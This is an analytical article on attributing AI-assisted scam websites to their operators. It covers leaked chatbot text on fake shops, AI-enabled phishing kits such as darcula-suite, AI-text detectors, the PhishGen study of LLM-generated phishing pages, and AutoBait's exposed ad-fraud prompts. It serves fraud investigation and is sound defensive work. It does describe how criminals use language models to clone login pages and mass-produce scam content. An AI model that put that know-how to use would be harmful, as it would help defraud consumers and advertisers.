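A leaked instruction is better evidence because a person had to write it. One coffee-themed fake store displayed a whole prompt, with instructions to change the sentence structure, stay within 500 words and "Focus on using English directly in the output". Two people are unlikely to write that awkward sentence independently, so searching for it could link shops with different names and products. But the operator may have copied the prompt from a tutorial, or a listing tool may send it for every customer. The phrase would then lead to a supplier, as the computer name on the RedVDS servers did.

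Models sometimes also reword the instruction they were given. On a fake shop for air-conditioning equipment, Netcraft found several versions of a request to modify each line while keeping its meaning. An investigator who searched for only one version could miss shops that displayed another, and so fail to link shops run by the same operator.

The most specific piece of leftover chatbot text in Netcraft's examples is the line "Certainly! Here are 50 more phrases for a family photo:", which appeared in spam emails that claimed to link to the recipient's family photos. Netcraft theorizes that the spammer asked ChatGPT for a list of phrases, then loaded the whole reply into a program that picks a line at random for each email. If so, two emails with this line almost certainly drew on the same list, although the spammer could have shared or sold it.

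### Amazon listings in new words

Many of the reworded descriptions appeared on shops that used SHOPYY, a Chinese e-commerce platform that provides hosting, domain registration and payment tools. Netcraft classed more than 66% of SHOPYY sites as fake stores, and between 18 and 21 November 2024 it found over 9,000 new ones with listings copied from Amazon's American site. The number of these stores had been growing since April, three months before Netcraft first saw LLM-written descriptions, so the copying seems to have started before the rewording.

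Rewording didn't always change much. In the title of one listing for a Nutribullet blender, the model had removed the word "personal" and added a remark about its work, but the title was otherwise almost identical to Amazon's. The leaked prompts included instructions to use keywords and reduce duplication, which suggests the operators mainly wanted to rank higher in search results. Any difficulty the rewording caused for investigators may have been accidental.

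The operators also left Amazon's product codes in their web addresses. The fake blender page's address contained B0CBWD3PN7, Amazon's code for the same blender. An investigator can use such codes to match descriptions of one product across many shops, however thoroughly a model has reworded them.

A single matching code doesn't identify an operator, since anyone can copy an Amazon listing. Many matching codes would be better evidence. If two shops stock the same 300 products out of Amazon's huge catalogue, they probably used the same list, though two operators could have bought that list from one seller. Netcraft does not report comparing the shops' product lists.

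The other features these shops shared are weaker evidence of a common operator. Many displayed the same "Trusted Store" seal, but so did fake shops that behaved differently, and Netcraft thought the seal might be a SHOPYY plug-in. Nearly all the fake SHOPYY stores (93.5%) used the cheap domain ending .shop, which is also popular with other scammers.

### The 100,000 domains made with AI tools

In August 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *Cybercriminals Use AI to Create Fake Websites That Look Just Like the Real Thing* reported that Netcraft had identified nearly 100,000 domains "created with the help of illicit AI tools". The domains imitated 194 brands across 68 countries, and Netcraft estimated that they made up 6% to 7% of all phishing activity.

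*Scammers Employ AI to Build Fake Versions of Real Websites* (PYMNTS, 2025) kept the original wording, but by February 2026 *AI makes it easier to code websites including ones that scam consumers* (McCarty Carino, 2026) described the sites more loosely as "100,000 AI-generated websites".

A Wall Street Journal article describes a tool that copies a page from a real company's site when a scammer enters the address, then adds forms to capture personal or card details. Most of the words on such a page would be the real company's. The article's main example, a group of shops imitating the retailer Joann Fabrics, may not have involved AI.

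The tool closely resembles darcula-suite, a program from darcula, a criminal service that rents out phishing kits by subscription. According to Netcraft's *AI-Enabled Darcula-Suite Makes Phishing Kits More Accessible, Easier to Deploy* (2025), the program downloads a real site's files and shows the user an editable copy. On 23 April 2025 darcula added generative AI, which can write a form, add fields to it and translate it. In a demonstration, someone copied Google's homepage, asked for an address form in Chinese, then had the AI translate it into English.

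The numbers are similar too. Netcraft had flagged more than 90,000 darcula phishing domains between March 2024 and the day after the AI features appeared. It also counts the brands and countries that other phishing services target, the same terms used for the 100,000 domains. In *Inside the Lighthouse and Lucid PhaaS Campaigns Targeting 316 Global Brands* (2025), all the services Netcraft tracked accounted for a combined 13.5% of phishing hostnames in June 2025, so 6% to 7% would be plausible for one large service.

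The Wall Street Journal does not name darcula, so this identification is an inference. Netcraft's *The Bleeding Edge of Phishing* (2025) had already reported blocking more than 95,000 darcula web addresses in about ten months, when the service still offered ready-made templates. If the tool was darcula and the two counts cover the same kind of domain, fewer than 10,000 of the domains could date from after the AI features arrived. The 100,000 figure therefore most likely counts domains that scammers set up with a kit that has AI features, including many set up before it had them. Even if the tool was not darcula, the figure counts domains set up with the tool, so it can't show how many had AI-written text.

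### Scamwise's 74%

A November report by Scamwise, a website-checking service, found AI-generated content on 74% of the shopping sites its system had classed as definite or likely scams, according to The Atlanta Focal's *AI Is Making Fake Online Stores Harder to Spot This Holiday Season* (2026). Users had submitted more than 250,000 shopping sites to Scamwise between March and October 2026, and the system put more than 100,000 of them in those two categories.

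People often submit a site because something about it already looks wrong, so the sample may not represent fake shops in general. Scamwise's system also decided which shops counted as scams. Scamwise's *Online Scam Storefronts Are the #1 Thing People Check* (2026) names domain age as one of the system's strongest signals. If AI-generated content is another, the system would be more likely to flag shops that have it, which would raise the 74%.

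The figure isn't comparable with Netcraft's 2024 counts of AI-written text, because "AI-generated content" could also include pictures and customer reviews. Still, such a high share suggests that AI content had become normal on fake shops by 2026.

### How detectors of AI text work

It is hard to tell whether an LLM wrote a page unless the text contains a leftover phrase from the model. Netcraft's Luke Wood calls it "not an exact science" in the company's *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut*. AI website builders often host new sites on their own free subdomains, which reveals the tool, but a scammer can remove that clue by using a separate domain. Monthly abuse reports to one such builder rose from fewer than 250 in January 2025 to more than 4,000 by October.

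Statistical detectors measure how predictable a text's words are. An LLM writes by giving every possible next word a probability and choosing among the likely ones, so its text tends to be predictable to other LLMs. A detector runs the finished text through a model and scores how surprising each word is, usually as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the word. A word with a probability of 1/2 scores 1, and a word with a probability of 1/100 scores about 6.6. A low average score suggests that a machine wrote the text.

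The average alone can mislead, because some subjects are surprising whoever writes about them. A detector called Binoculars corrects for this with two models:

score = (how surprising model A finds the text) / (how surprising model A finds model B's predictions for the same text)

An unusual subject raises both numbers, so it affects the ratio less. Human writers tend to choose words that both models rate as improbable, and this raises only the top number. A low ratio is therefore a sign that a machine wrote the text.

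He, Govindan and Madhyastha (2025), in *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?*, used the detector Binoculars to classify whole websites as mostly LLM-written or not. They chose it because it beat 11 other detectors in their tests, but it still misjudged many individual pages, including privacy notices, lists of links and short texts. Their program therefore discarded pages with little text, pages made up largely of lists, tables or links, and text that repeated within a site. It then scored at least 15 of the remaining pages from each site, and a classifier labelled the site based on the spread of those scores.

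The researchers trained and tested the classifier on 120 sites. Half were human-written company sites and personal blogs, and the other half were imitations they made with two AI website builders. When they trained it on the company sites and tested it on the personal ones, or the other way round, it classified every site correctly.

Real websites were less clear-cut, and many seemed to mix human and machine text. He and colleagues searched Bing for 2,000 how-to article titles and had enough pages to judge 10,232 of the resulting sites. The classifier labelled 1,019 of them (9.96%) as mostly LLM-written. In a random sample from a web archive, it flagged 77 of the 764 newest sites (10.08%). It also flagged 1.22% of sites archived entirely before ChatGPT's launch, and those flags must be mistakes. At that rate, about nine of the 77 would be false alarms.

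This method is a poor fit for fake shops. Product descriptions are often short or written as bullet points, so the program would throw many of them away, and a small shop might not have 15 usable pages.

### Why AI text is a poor test for fraud

Treating AI-written text as a sign of fraud would flag many honest shops as scams, even with a perfect detector, because honest shops use LLMs too and far outnumber fake ones. Bitaab and colleagues classed about 4% of the shopping sites in their crawl as fraudulent. Suppose that 4% of 10,000 shops are scams, and that 74% of the scam shops and 10% of the honest ones have AI-written text. A perfect detector would then flag 296 scam shops and 960 honest ones.

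| | Scam shops | Honest shops |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written text | 296 | 960 |
| No AI-written text | 104 | 8,640 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 |

Of the 1,256 shops with AI-written text, only 24% are scams. If 30% of honest shops had it, the share would fall to 9%.

These inputs are rough. The 74% covers AI content of any kind, and the 10% comes from websites in general in 2025. Honest shops have as much reason as scammers to save time on product descriptions, so the share of them using AI text in 2026 is probably higher than 10%. AI text might still be useful alongside other evidence, such as a domain registered last week.

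### Matching text after rewriting

Two scam shops that both have AI-written text need not have anything else in common, so an investigator who wants to link them has to compare what the text says. Exact matching fails even after light rewording. Take two invented descriptions of one product:

- "This stainless steel pot heats evenly and works on every type of stove."
- "Made from stainless steel, the pot spreads heat evenly and suits any stove."

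A common way to compare texts is to count the three-word sequences they share. Each of these sentences has 11, and they share none. Counting single words works slightly better, because 6 of the 20 different words appear in both sentences. But many unrelated pages about pots would score as high.

Lu, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, compared scam messages by meaning instead. They collected 175,430 message exchanges that people had posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. A language model turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two embeddings **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

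similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

Lu and colleagues report that over 95% of the messages were alike in meaning but not in sentence structure. They seem to have reached this figure by setting aside the heavily templated scams, which made up less than 5%, and counting the rest. "Alike in meaning" may therefore mean little more than that the messages were of the same broad type, such as romance scams.

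LLMs may not explain the variety. The messages date back to more than two years before ChatGPT's release, and Lu and colleagues could not tell which ones a machine had written. About half the dataset is scams that start a conversation, and conversations differ because victims give different answers. Some scams that only need a click were still highly repetitive. Fake parcel-delivery messages were 96% similar on average and differed mainly in which courier they named.

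Comparing meanings would match the two descriptions of the pot, but it would also match an honest shop's description of the same pot, because the comparison measures what a text is about and little that is particular to its writer. A strict cut-off lowers recall by excluding heavily reworded copies, and a loose one lowers precision by including every shop that sells pots.

Comparing texts by meaning is more useful when they share invented details that an unrelated writer would have no reason to include. Netcraft found a fake investment site called Cleveland Invest that listed "six key strengths" of a company that didn't exist. Another site, Britannic Finance, had the same text with many words replaced by synonyms. Exact matching could easily miss this pair, while a comparison by meaning would probably find it. Netcraft thought one criminal had copied another, but a single operator could also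 have reworded the first site to make the second. The text can show that one page came from the other, but not who rewrote it.

Exact matching still works on anything the operator leaves unchanged, such as the browser-tab title that Malwarebytes found on more than 20,000 shops. Photographs can also stay the same across shops. In January, the Associated Press (2026) described two online boutiques, one of which claimed to be run by twin sisters whose mother had opened it in 1972. Both sold many of the same Nordic sweaters with identical stock images, and both had domains registered in China the previous November. The shared images link the shops even if their stories differ, but they could have come from a wholesaler that supplies both.

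## Phishing pages generated by language models compared with phishing kits

A fake shop can have any name and sell anything, but a phishing page has to look like a particular company's login page, so unrelated criminals imitating the same company produce similar pages. Many phishers also start from the same phishing kits. To show that LLMs make phishing pages more alike, or more varied, a study has to compare them with how alike pages built from kits already were.

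### How much code the kits share

*An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) compares the PHP code of 1,300 phishing kits from 2020 to 2023. This code runs on the server and handles whatever the victim types in. The comparison did not include the pages' appearance. Slightly under half of the kits came from a public collection and the rest from a security company's daily feed.

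Renaming a few variables changes a program's text but not its structure, so the researchers compared structure. Their software drew a graph of each program, with a point for every block of code and a line from each block to any block that could run next. For example, a block that checks a visitor's IP address might lead either to the fake login page or to an error message. The graph also recorded which functions call which. An algorithm called Node2Vec then turned each point into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to points in similar surroundings. The researchers then measured the distances between kits and grouped the closest ones.

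This gave 171 groups. 276 kits (21%) were structurally identical, which seems to mean that each had at least one exact match in the collection.

The largest group had 17 kits, aimed at banks including Wells Fargo and Bank of America. They all used the same code to email the stolen data, but they did not all send it to the same address. An investigator who grouped the kits by code would have put all 17 in one campaign. The addresses suggest that several people used copies of one kit, although one person could have had several mailboxes.

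In phishing, the address that receives the stolen passwords serves the same purpose as a payment rail. It is better evidence of who runs a page than the surrounding code, but it rarely links one kit to another. Ousat and colleagues found 456 email addresses in the kits, and only 20 of them appeared in more than one kit. By contrast, 126 kits contained an identical set of files for blocking unwanted visitors, such as search engines and security companies, and these files had evidently been copied from kit to kit.

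### A hidden field on pages aimed at German universities

In September 2022, people at the Westphalian University of Applied Sciences received an email in faulty German saying that their mailbox was full. It linked to a plain login form that looked nothing like the university's own. Three more waves of email followed by February 2023. Springer, Senkowski and colleagues, most of whom work at the university, searched for related pages and described the search in *A Case Study of a Phishing Cluster Targeting German Universities* (2026).

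They searched urlscan.io for pages that looked like one of the forms, then went through everything else it had saved from the same domains. They found 270 phishing sites dating from March 2020 to October 2023. The sites targeted at least 93 universities, including 58 in Germany, or about one in seven of the country's universities.

Anyone could make a form this plain, so the researchers also examined its code. The pages contained a hidden field named "datacheck", filled with an odd email address. Many of them sent the victim's password to a script called HiTman2.php. Web searches for the field's contents and the script's name turned up only a few sites, all with academic targets. The researchers found no matching kit on GitHub or criminal forums.

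Victims never see the hidden field or the script's name, and two people are very unlikely to have invented both independently. The pages almost certainly share a source. Springer and colleagues are careful about going further. They describe the evidence as consistent with "a single intrusion set, if not a singular actor", and say that a kit could be circulating in private. (They are less careful later in the paper, where they refer simply to "the actor".)

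However, they don't report how many of the 270 sites had the hidden field or the script. They collected the sites by appearance and shared domains, so the field and the script, which are the best evidence, may be present on only some of them.

The emails provide another kind of evidence. The researchers examined 24 emails involving 14 German academic institutions. In every case, the sender had connected through one university's network and used an account at a second university to write to people at a third. Someone who bought the kit would get the form and the script, but not the stolen university accounts or the habit of using them this way. This evidence would remain the same even if an operator had an LLM redesign the form every week.

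### What PhishGen measured

In *PHISHGEN*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models imitate the login pages of Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and the American bank Wells Fargo. Each model received several hundred prompts per brand, most of them variations on a few basic requests. Some prompts described the page in words, while others included a screenshot or the real page's HTML. After removing blank and broken pages, the researchers had 28,121 left, none of which they put online.

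The comparison set contained 64 real phishing kits aimed at the same four brands. They came from a collection of 4,409 kits that an industry group gathered between July 2021 and March 2025.

The researchers took a screenshot of each page and used FastDup to group near-duplicate images, with a similarity threshold of 0.96. They did this separately for each model and brand, and measured homogeneity as the share of pages in the largest group. GPT-4.1, for instance, produced 498 valid Amazon pages, of which 487 (97.8%) fell into one group. Over all models and brands, 20,533 of the 28,121 pages (73.0%) were in their model's largest group for the brand. For the kits, the figure was 13 of 64 (20.3%).

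| Brand | Kits in largest group | GPT-4.1 | Qwen 3 | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 of 13 (38.5%) | 97.8% | 92.3% | 52.1% |
| Facebook | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 92.9% | 83.0% | 54.5% |
| PayPal | 1 of 6 (16.7%) | 88.1% | 90.7% | 45.2% |
| Wells Fargo | 5 of 19 (26.3%) | 78.9% | 80.5% | 47.7% |

Phi, a small model from Microsoft, produced the most varied pages overall, but about half of its pages for each brand still fell into one group.

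From start to finish, 38.7% of the generated pages worked, compared with 57.8% of the kits. A phishing page that doesn't save the password is useless to criminals, so the models whose pages usually worked matter most. For the three models whose pages worked most often, between 83% and 92% of pages were in the largest group, compared with an average of 73.0%. An operator who tried several models and kept one that worked would therefore probably get more uniform pages than average.

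The 73.0% figure is for pages generated by the same model. Ji and colleagues also calculated homogeneity for each type of prompt and got 55.5% overall. They don't explain how they formed these groups, but the lower figure suggests that they pooled pages from different models. If so, pages from different models often matched each other too.

### Effects of the prompt

Prompts that included a screenshot produced less varied pages. Between 60.7% and 65.0% of these pages fell into the largest group, compared with 45.5% to 58.8% for prompts without a screenshot. This is expected, since a model given only a description has to decide how the page should look. Screenshots also produced better copies. People who compared the pages with the real sites gave those made from screenshots average scores of 2.35 to 2.54 out of 5, compared with 1.35 to 2.07 for the others. Operators who want convincing pages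 therefore have a reason to use screenshots, even though the resulting pages are more alike.

The size of the effect is uncertain because only ten of the 14 models could read images. The paper's figures imply that these ten had an overall homogeneity of 76%, against 66% for the other four. The ten may be more repetitive even without screenshots, or the screenshots may have made their output more repetitive. Results for the same ten models without screenshots would distinguish between these explanations, but Ji and colleagues don't give them.

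### Shared habits in the code

The researchers also compared the pages' CSS, the code that controls colours, spacing and typefaces. Of the generated pages with a form, 45.3% had a form with a shadow and 43.7% had one with rounded corners. Neither setting was among the ten most common for the kits' forms. Of the kits with buttons, 78.0% set a typeface for them, which was not among the ten most common settings for generated buttons.

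Ten of the 56 phishing kits with forms used "-moz-box-sizing", a setting for old versions of the Firefox browser, presumably because their makers had copied it from an old page. LLM-generated pages hardly ever included it. The kits' HTML was also much longer, averaging 28,551 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 199 to 811 for the various models.

These habits might show that an LLM wrote a page, but they are less useful for identifying which LLM. The open models chose very similar CSS settings for their buttons, with most pairs scoring above 0.92 on a scale where 1 means identical. The version of GPT-5 in the study differed most from the open models, with scores of 0.78 to 0.83.

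Ji and colleagues call these features "candidate" fingerprints, which seems right because they compared the generated pages with phishing kits and the four brands' real login pages, but not with a large sample of legitimate websites. Many legitimate sites have shadows and rounded corners, and LLMs also write many legitimate sites.

### Why a logo detector misses generated pages

Phishpedia, a program that recognises brands by their logos, detected 34 of the 64 kits (53.1%) but only 15.5% of the generated pages. Kits usually contain the impersonated company's real logo as an image file. The models mostly had to recreate the logo in code, and they usually failed or left it out.

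In a separate check, Google's image-recognition service found the right logo on 42.2% of kits and 18.2% of generated pages. Both figures are probably too low, because the service didn't find the Wells Fargo logo on any page or kit, even though Phishpedia, which needs a logo to work, recognised nine of the 19 Wells Fargo kits.

The 15.5% is an average of very different results. Phishpedia caught 86.5% of GPT-4.1's Amazon pages and none of the Amazon pages made by several weaker models. Many of the missed pages were poor imitations that might not have fooled anyone.

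Investigators often use a detector to collect the sites they later group by operator. Pages the detector misses leave gaps in the collection, and these gaps cause false splits, in which one operator's sites are placed in separate groups.

### Whether the comparison with kits is fair

The comparison of 73.0% with 20.3% doesn't show that phishing pages will become more alike as criminals move from kits to LLMs.

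The kit figure is based on very few kits. PayPal's 16.7% is one kit out of six, so no two PayPal kits matched. If two more of the Amazon kits had matched, Amazon's figure would have risen from 38.5% to 53.8%. Sample size may also affect the clustering. If FastDup links images in chains, as in a connected component, a set of 500 screenshots has many more intermediate images that could complete a chain than a set of 13 does.

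The kits also came from many authors over nearly four years, whereas each model's pages came from one source. A fairer comparison would use a mixture of pages from different models, in the proportions that criminals use those models, but nobody knows those proportions. The 55.5% figure may be closer to that comparison, but it gives every model roughly equal weight.

Ji and colleagues counted each kit once, but criminals install a kit many times. They cite Lee and colleagues, who found that phishers had used the same landing-page script on an average of about 47 domains. Ten kits used that often would make 470 sites, each with 46 near-copies. Someone who counted sites instead of kits could easily find that sites made with kits are more alike than sites made with LLMs.

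The results also depend on the prompts, which the researchers wrote themselves. Real phishers may ask for quite different things. The researchers also replaced 9,383 pages, equal to a third of the final total, because they had faults such as missing brand elements or wrong layouts. They generated those pages again with added instructions in the prompts, which probably made the final set look more alike.

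Some of the similarity comes from accuracy, since the pages all imitated the same four login pages and perfect copies of a page would be identical. GPT-4.1's Amazon pages were the most uniform in the study and also scored best for resembling the real site. But accuracy can't explain the 82% to 88% homogeneity of GPT-5's pages, most of which didn't mention the brand, because GPT-5 kept producing the same generic login page.

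Finally, the models are old. The newest dates from November 2025, and many of the others were small even for that time. OpenAI has since released models including GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The study shows that one model tends to produce similar pages for similar requests, which is enough to create a risk of wrongly grouping different operators' pages together.

### Sameness in ordinary websites built with AI

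The same thing happens when people aren't copying a particular page. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026) studied 73 promotional websites that graduate students built by describing what they wanted to an AI tool. The course strongly recommended Lovable, a popular website builder. Each student designed for a different real business, and the marking scheme rewarded original design.

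The researchers used a vision model to turn each homepage into a list of numbers, then compared every pair on a scale where 100 means identical. The average score was 22.8. The two most similar sites, which scored 86, belonged to unrelated IT consultancies and came from different students. Of the 73 sites, 64 fell into six groups, though other reasonable settings gave three to twelve groups.

They also calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct designs a set contains. Ten identical pages would score 1, ten unrelated pages would score 10, and five copies each of two unrelated designs would score 2. The 73 sites scored 12.

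It isn't clear how much of this similarity the tool caused. The students had attended the same lectures, and some had pasted text from the marking scheme into their prompts. Boussioux and colleagues had no comparable set of small-business sites made in other ways. Many such sites are built from templates and might look just as similar.

Newer models still produce similar pages when given the same request repeatedly. In *Mine, Sample, Render*, Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026) had each model answer 100 webpage requests ten times each. The ten pages for each request had an average Vendi score of 2.4 for GPT-5.5 and 3.2 for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. A score near 10 was unlikely because all ten pages had to present the same text and pictures. But when the researchers added a different random list of design features each time they sent a request, the score rose to about 4.1 for both models.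 The similarity therefore depends partly on how people use the models, and an operator could get more variety with little effort.

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* that sites built by prompting look alike because people usually leave most design decisions open and the model fills the gaps with its defaults. They base this on other people's accounts and a trial of six tools, and don't measure the effect. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) has some data that fit this explanation. In 85 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, adding design instructions to the prompt changed how the application looked, but changing the model version or increasing its reasoning effort did not.

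This also explains why screenshots were associated with less variety in PhishGen, even though the system in *InfiniteWeb* (2026), which generates practice websites for training AI agents, uses them to make its sites more varied. InfiniteWeb draws on screenshots of many different real sites, whereas every screenshot prompt for a brand in PhishGen pointed to the same login page.

### Why a fingerprint identifies the generator

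There are some signs that language models have recognisable design styles. *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 tended to use textured or patterned backgrounds, while Kimi K2.5 was good at harmonious colours. These are impressions from a few examples, and the paper did not test whether the model could be identified from the page.

Even a perfect program of this kind would reveal little about who ran the site. If it traced two phishing pages to the same model, the pages could still come from different users of that model. Like the computer name on the RedVDS servers, the fingerprint identifies a supplier, and a popular chatbot has far more customers than RedVDS did. A match between two kits leaves fewer possible operators, especially if the kit circulates only privately, as the one aimed at German universities may do.

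The fingerprint can also cause false splits, because an operator who switched models halfway through a campaign would appear to be two people.

Exact copies of a generated page are much better evidence of a link between scam sites than a similar style, which two people could get independently from the same chatbot. DeepSeek wrote the payment site on the server that Sicuranext examined, and criminals then copied one version 421 times. A model is very unlikely to write the same long file twice, so identical files mean that somebody copied one. They still don't prove a common operator, because a stranger could have made the copy.

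### An invented example

The value of a match depends on how often unrelated sites match by chance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, makes this precise:

odds after the match = odds before × (chance of a match if the operator is the same / chance of a match if the operators are different)

The following numbers are invented. An investigator compares pairs of phishing pages. Before the investigator looks at their designs, the odds that a pair has a common operator are 1 to 1,000. Pairs with a common operator have matching designs 60% of the time.

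Suppose that before LLMs, unrelated pages matched 0.1% of the time. The ratio in the formula is then 60 / 0.1 = 600, and the odds after a match are 600 to 1,000, a probability of about 37%. That is high enough to make the pair well worth investigating, though it isn't proof.

If many phishers use the same few models and unrelated pages match 5% of the time, the ratio falls to 60 / 5 = 12. The odds that a matching pair has a common operator are then 12 to 1,000, a probability of about 1%. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 pairs with a common operator and 1,000,000 pairs without one.

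| Unrelated pairs that match | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 600 | 1,000 | 37.5% |
| 5% | 600 | 50,000 | 1.2% |

The investigator finds the same 600 correct matches in both cases, so pairwise recall doesn't change. Precision collapses because the false matches multiply.

The real rate of chance matches depends on what counts as a match and which pages an investigator compares. Among the student websites, 38 of 2,628 pairs (1.4%) scored above 70 for similarity, and four (0.15%) scored above 80. Phishing pages for one brand can match by chance far more often. If 73% of a model's pages fall into one group, two pages picked at random will both be in it about 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73). With that rate in the formula, a match would raise the probability of a common operator only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

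The 60% figure could fall too, because it depends on operators reusing their designs. If an operator asked the model for a new page each time, those pages might be no more alike than pages made by different operators with the same model and prompt. The ratio would then be 1, and a match would not be evidence of a common operator.

Comparing more design features may not strengthen the evidence for a common operator. Suppose the layout, typeface and CSS settings each have a likelihood ratio of 12. Multiplying them gives 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728, which would raise the probability of a common operator to 63%. But multiplication is valid only if the matches are independent, and all three could come from the same model's defaults. If so, the investigator has counted one piece of evidence three times, and the probability is still close to 1%.

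The operator has to choose the address that receives stolen passwords, so a shared address can be strong evidence of a common operator. Suppose that 20% of pairs with a common operator share such an address, but only one in 100,000 unrelated pairs do. A shared address is then 20,000 times as likely if the pages have a common operator, which puts the probability that they do at about 95% before the investigator has looked at the designs. This assumes that the address belongs to the person running the page and didn't come with the kit. Of the 64 kits in PhishGen, 13 still had a placeholder for the address, so at least some kit makers leave it for the buyer to fill in.

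## AutoBait and the prompts left in its code

Investigators seldom see the prompts used to generate a scam site's text, but the operators of AutoBait, a network of more than 200 websites, left theirs in the sites' code. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026) described the network in *DV Exclusive* in March. They work for DoubleVerify, a company that checks where its clients' online adverts appear.

The AutoBait sites posed as independent lifestyle blogs and made money by packing slideshow articles with adverts. The victims were the advertisers, who paid to appear on pages that existed only to show adverts. AutoBait was therefore ad fraud rather than a shop or phishing scam, but it still matters for tracing scam sites because someone who generates hundreds of fake shops could leave the same evidence.

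AutoBait is a tiny part of a larger business. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* reports that the data company Deepsee.io had 221,194 low-quality AI-generated domains on its list in June 2026, up from 96,791 a year earlier.

### The settings and prompts

JavaScript is code that a website sends to each visitor's browser, so anyone who opens the site can read it. AutoBait's JavaScript contained a block of settings for the program that made its pages, including the name of the image generator, Flux 1.1 Pro. The published code doesn't include the name of the language model that wrote the text.

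The block also held prompts for articles, trivia quizzes and personality quizzes. The article prompt was a template with slots for the title, summary length and number of slides. Judging by the prompts, the program filled the slots and had a language model write a headline and a paragraph for each slide. It then put each headline and paragraph into a second prompt to get a description of a matching photograph, which Flux turned into a picture.

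The article prompt is several hundred words long. It specifies plain headlines of four to seven words, alarming paragraphs of 50 to 70 words, and the most shocking slides first. The pictures had to look "casually taken on a smartphone by a real person".

Nagornov and colleagues put the cost at 4 cents a slide. The longest articles had 56 slides, so a page cost at most $2.24. The published settings contain no prices, so the 4 cents is probably the image generator's charge per picture, with the text costing a little extra. Each slide could hold eight adverts, and a visitor who clicked through all 56 would load at least 448. If each advert earned half a cent, one such visitor would cover the cost of the page. Most visitors presumably left much sooner, and the operators also had to pay for domains, hosting and perhaps traffic.

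The total loss to advertisers is unknown. The evidence does not establish the loss of "millions" claimed in PPC Land's headline, *DoubleVerify exposes AutoBait, an AI slop network costing advertisers millions*. Nagornov and colleagues report that tens of millions of adverts were shown, but they give no sum of money. Even 90 million adverts would have to cost about $22 per thousand to reach $2 million, which would be a high price for a clickbait site.

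### Why a prompt can link sites better than an article

The same prompt can produce completely different articles. If an operator used AutoBait's template for an article about moles on one site and an article about car repairs on another, the two would have few words in common. Comparing the articles would probably miss the connection, but comparing the sites' code would reveal the shared prompt.

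Articles from unrelated publishers can also resemble each other. *SlopShape* (2026) found that company blog posts generated by five AI models shared a measurable structure, and that nine features accounted for most of it. Like the design habits of generated phishing pages, this structure is a sign of AI use, not of a common operator.

Even recognising AI text is getting harder. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) tested a classifier based on the AI-text detector Binoculars. The classifier missed only about 2% of the sites made for the study with Wix's AI website builder in 2025. After Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, the classifier missed all 67 new sites. A change of model would not affect a search for the prompts left in AutoBait's code.

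Two people are very unlikely to write the same several hundred words independently, and AutoBait's prompts also contain distinctive mistakes. A stray "h" follows the slot for the summary length. The trivia prompt specifies three possible answers to each question but numbers them as if there were four. It also requires 100 questions, each with a marked correct answer, but exactly three correct-answer fields in total. If another site's code had the same mistakes, its prompts would almost certainly have come from the same source.

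The rest of the settings block is less distinctive. Anyone can pay to use Flux, so finding its name on two sites is weak evidence that the same operator runs both.

However, sites whose prompts come from the same source may have different operators. Any visitor could have copied the prompts from the JavaScript, or a developer could have sold the system to several customers. Since 4 March 2026, scammers have also been able to copy the prompts, including their mistakes, from DoubleVerify's website. A match in an archived page from before that date is therefore better evidence than a match on a newer site.

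Operators can also easily hide their prompts by keeping them on the server, where visitors can't read them. An investigator who already has the prompts could then look for pages that follow their unusual rules, such as quizzes with exactly 100 questions and three possible results. This would be a reasonable way to find candidate sites, but other quiz makers might use the same numbers.

### What the AutoBait report leaves out

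Nagornov and colleagues report that the sites had the same AI-generated articles and images, and that their JavaScript contained the code for making them. Identical articles, like identical code files, are a sign of copying. Together with the exposed code, they are good evidence that the sites had a common source.

The report doesn't explain how the researchers found the 200 domains, or how many of them contained the prompts. If only a few did, the case for including the rest depends mainly on the shared articles and images, which another site could have copied. The report also doesn't list the domains, so outsiders can't check the grouping. DoubleVerify sells a tool for avoiding such sites, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the size of the problem.

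The report also does not identify the operators. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* attributes all the sites to a single group. The researchers call the network "coordinated", which may mean the same thing, but they publish no evidence to rule out that several customers of one supplier run the sites.

Axios also reports that many of the domains had belonged to real websites whose owners let the registration lapse. One was connected to a financial blogger who had died. As with BogusBazaar's expired domains, older registration records would identify the previous owners rather than the current operators.

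### Seller IDs as payment records

The most useful missing evidence is a record of where the advertising money went. Websites usually sell advertising space through automated auctions run by ad exchanges. Each seller has an ID at the exchange, and the payment goes to the account that the ID belongs to (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022, *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation*). A seller ID can therefore link ad-funded sites much as a merchant ID links shops.

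Seller IDs are also easier to collect, because websites publish them. Since 2017, many sites have had a public file called ads.txt that lists the accounts allowed to sell their advertising space. A typical entry looks like this:

`google.com, pub-1234567890123456, DIRECT`

The entry gives the exchange, the seller ID and the type of account. DIRECT means the site's owner controls the account, while RESELLER means another company sells the ad space for the owner. Exchanges publish a matching file, sellers.json, with the name of each account holder unless the holder has asked to keep it confidential.

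He and Govindan used advertising IDs to look for common owners among websites with mostly AI-written text. The largest group had 18 sites that shared one ID for AdSense, Google's advertising service. Together, the sites had published more than 290,000 posts on narrow subjects such as eggs, and each site credited all its posts to one invented author. Fourteen of the sites used six different combinations of software, so grouping the sites by software would have split them up.

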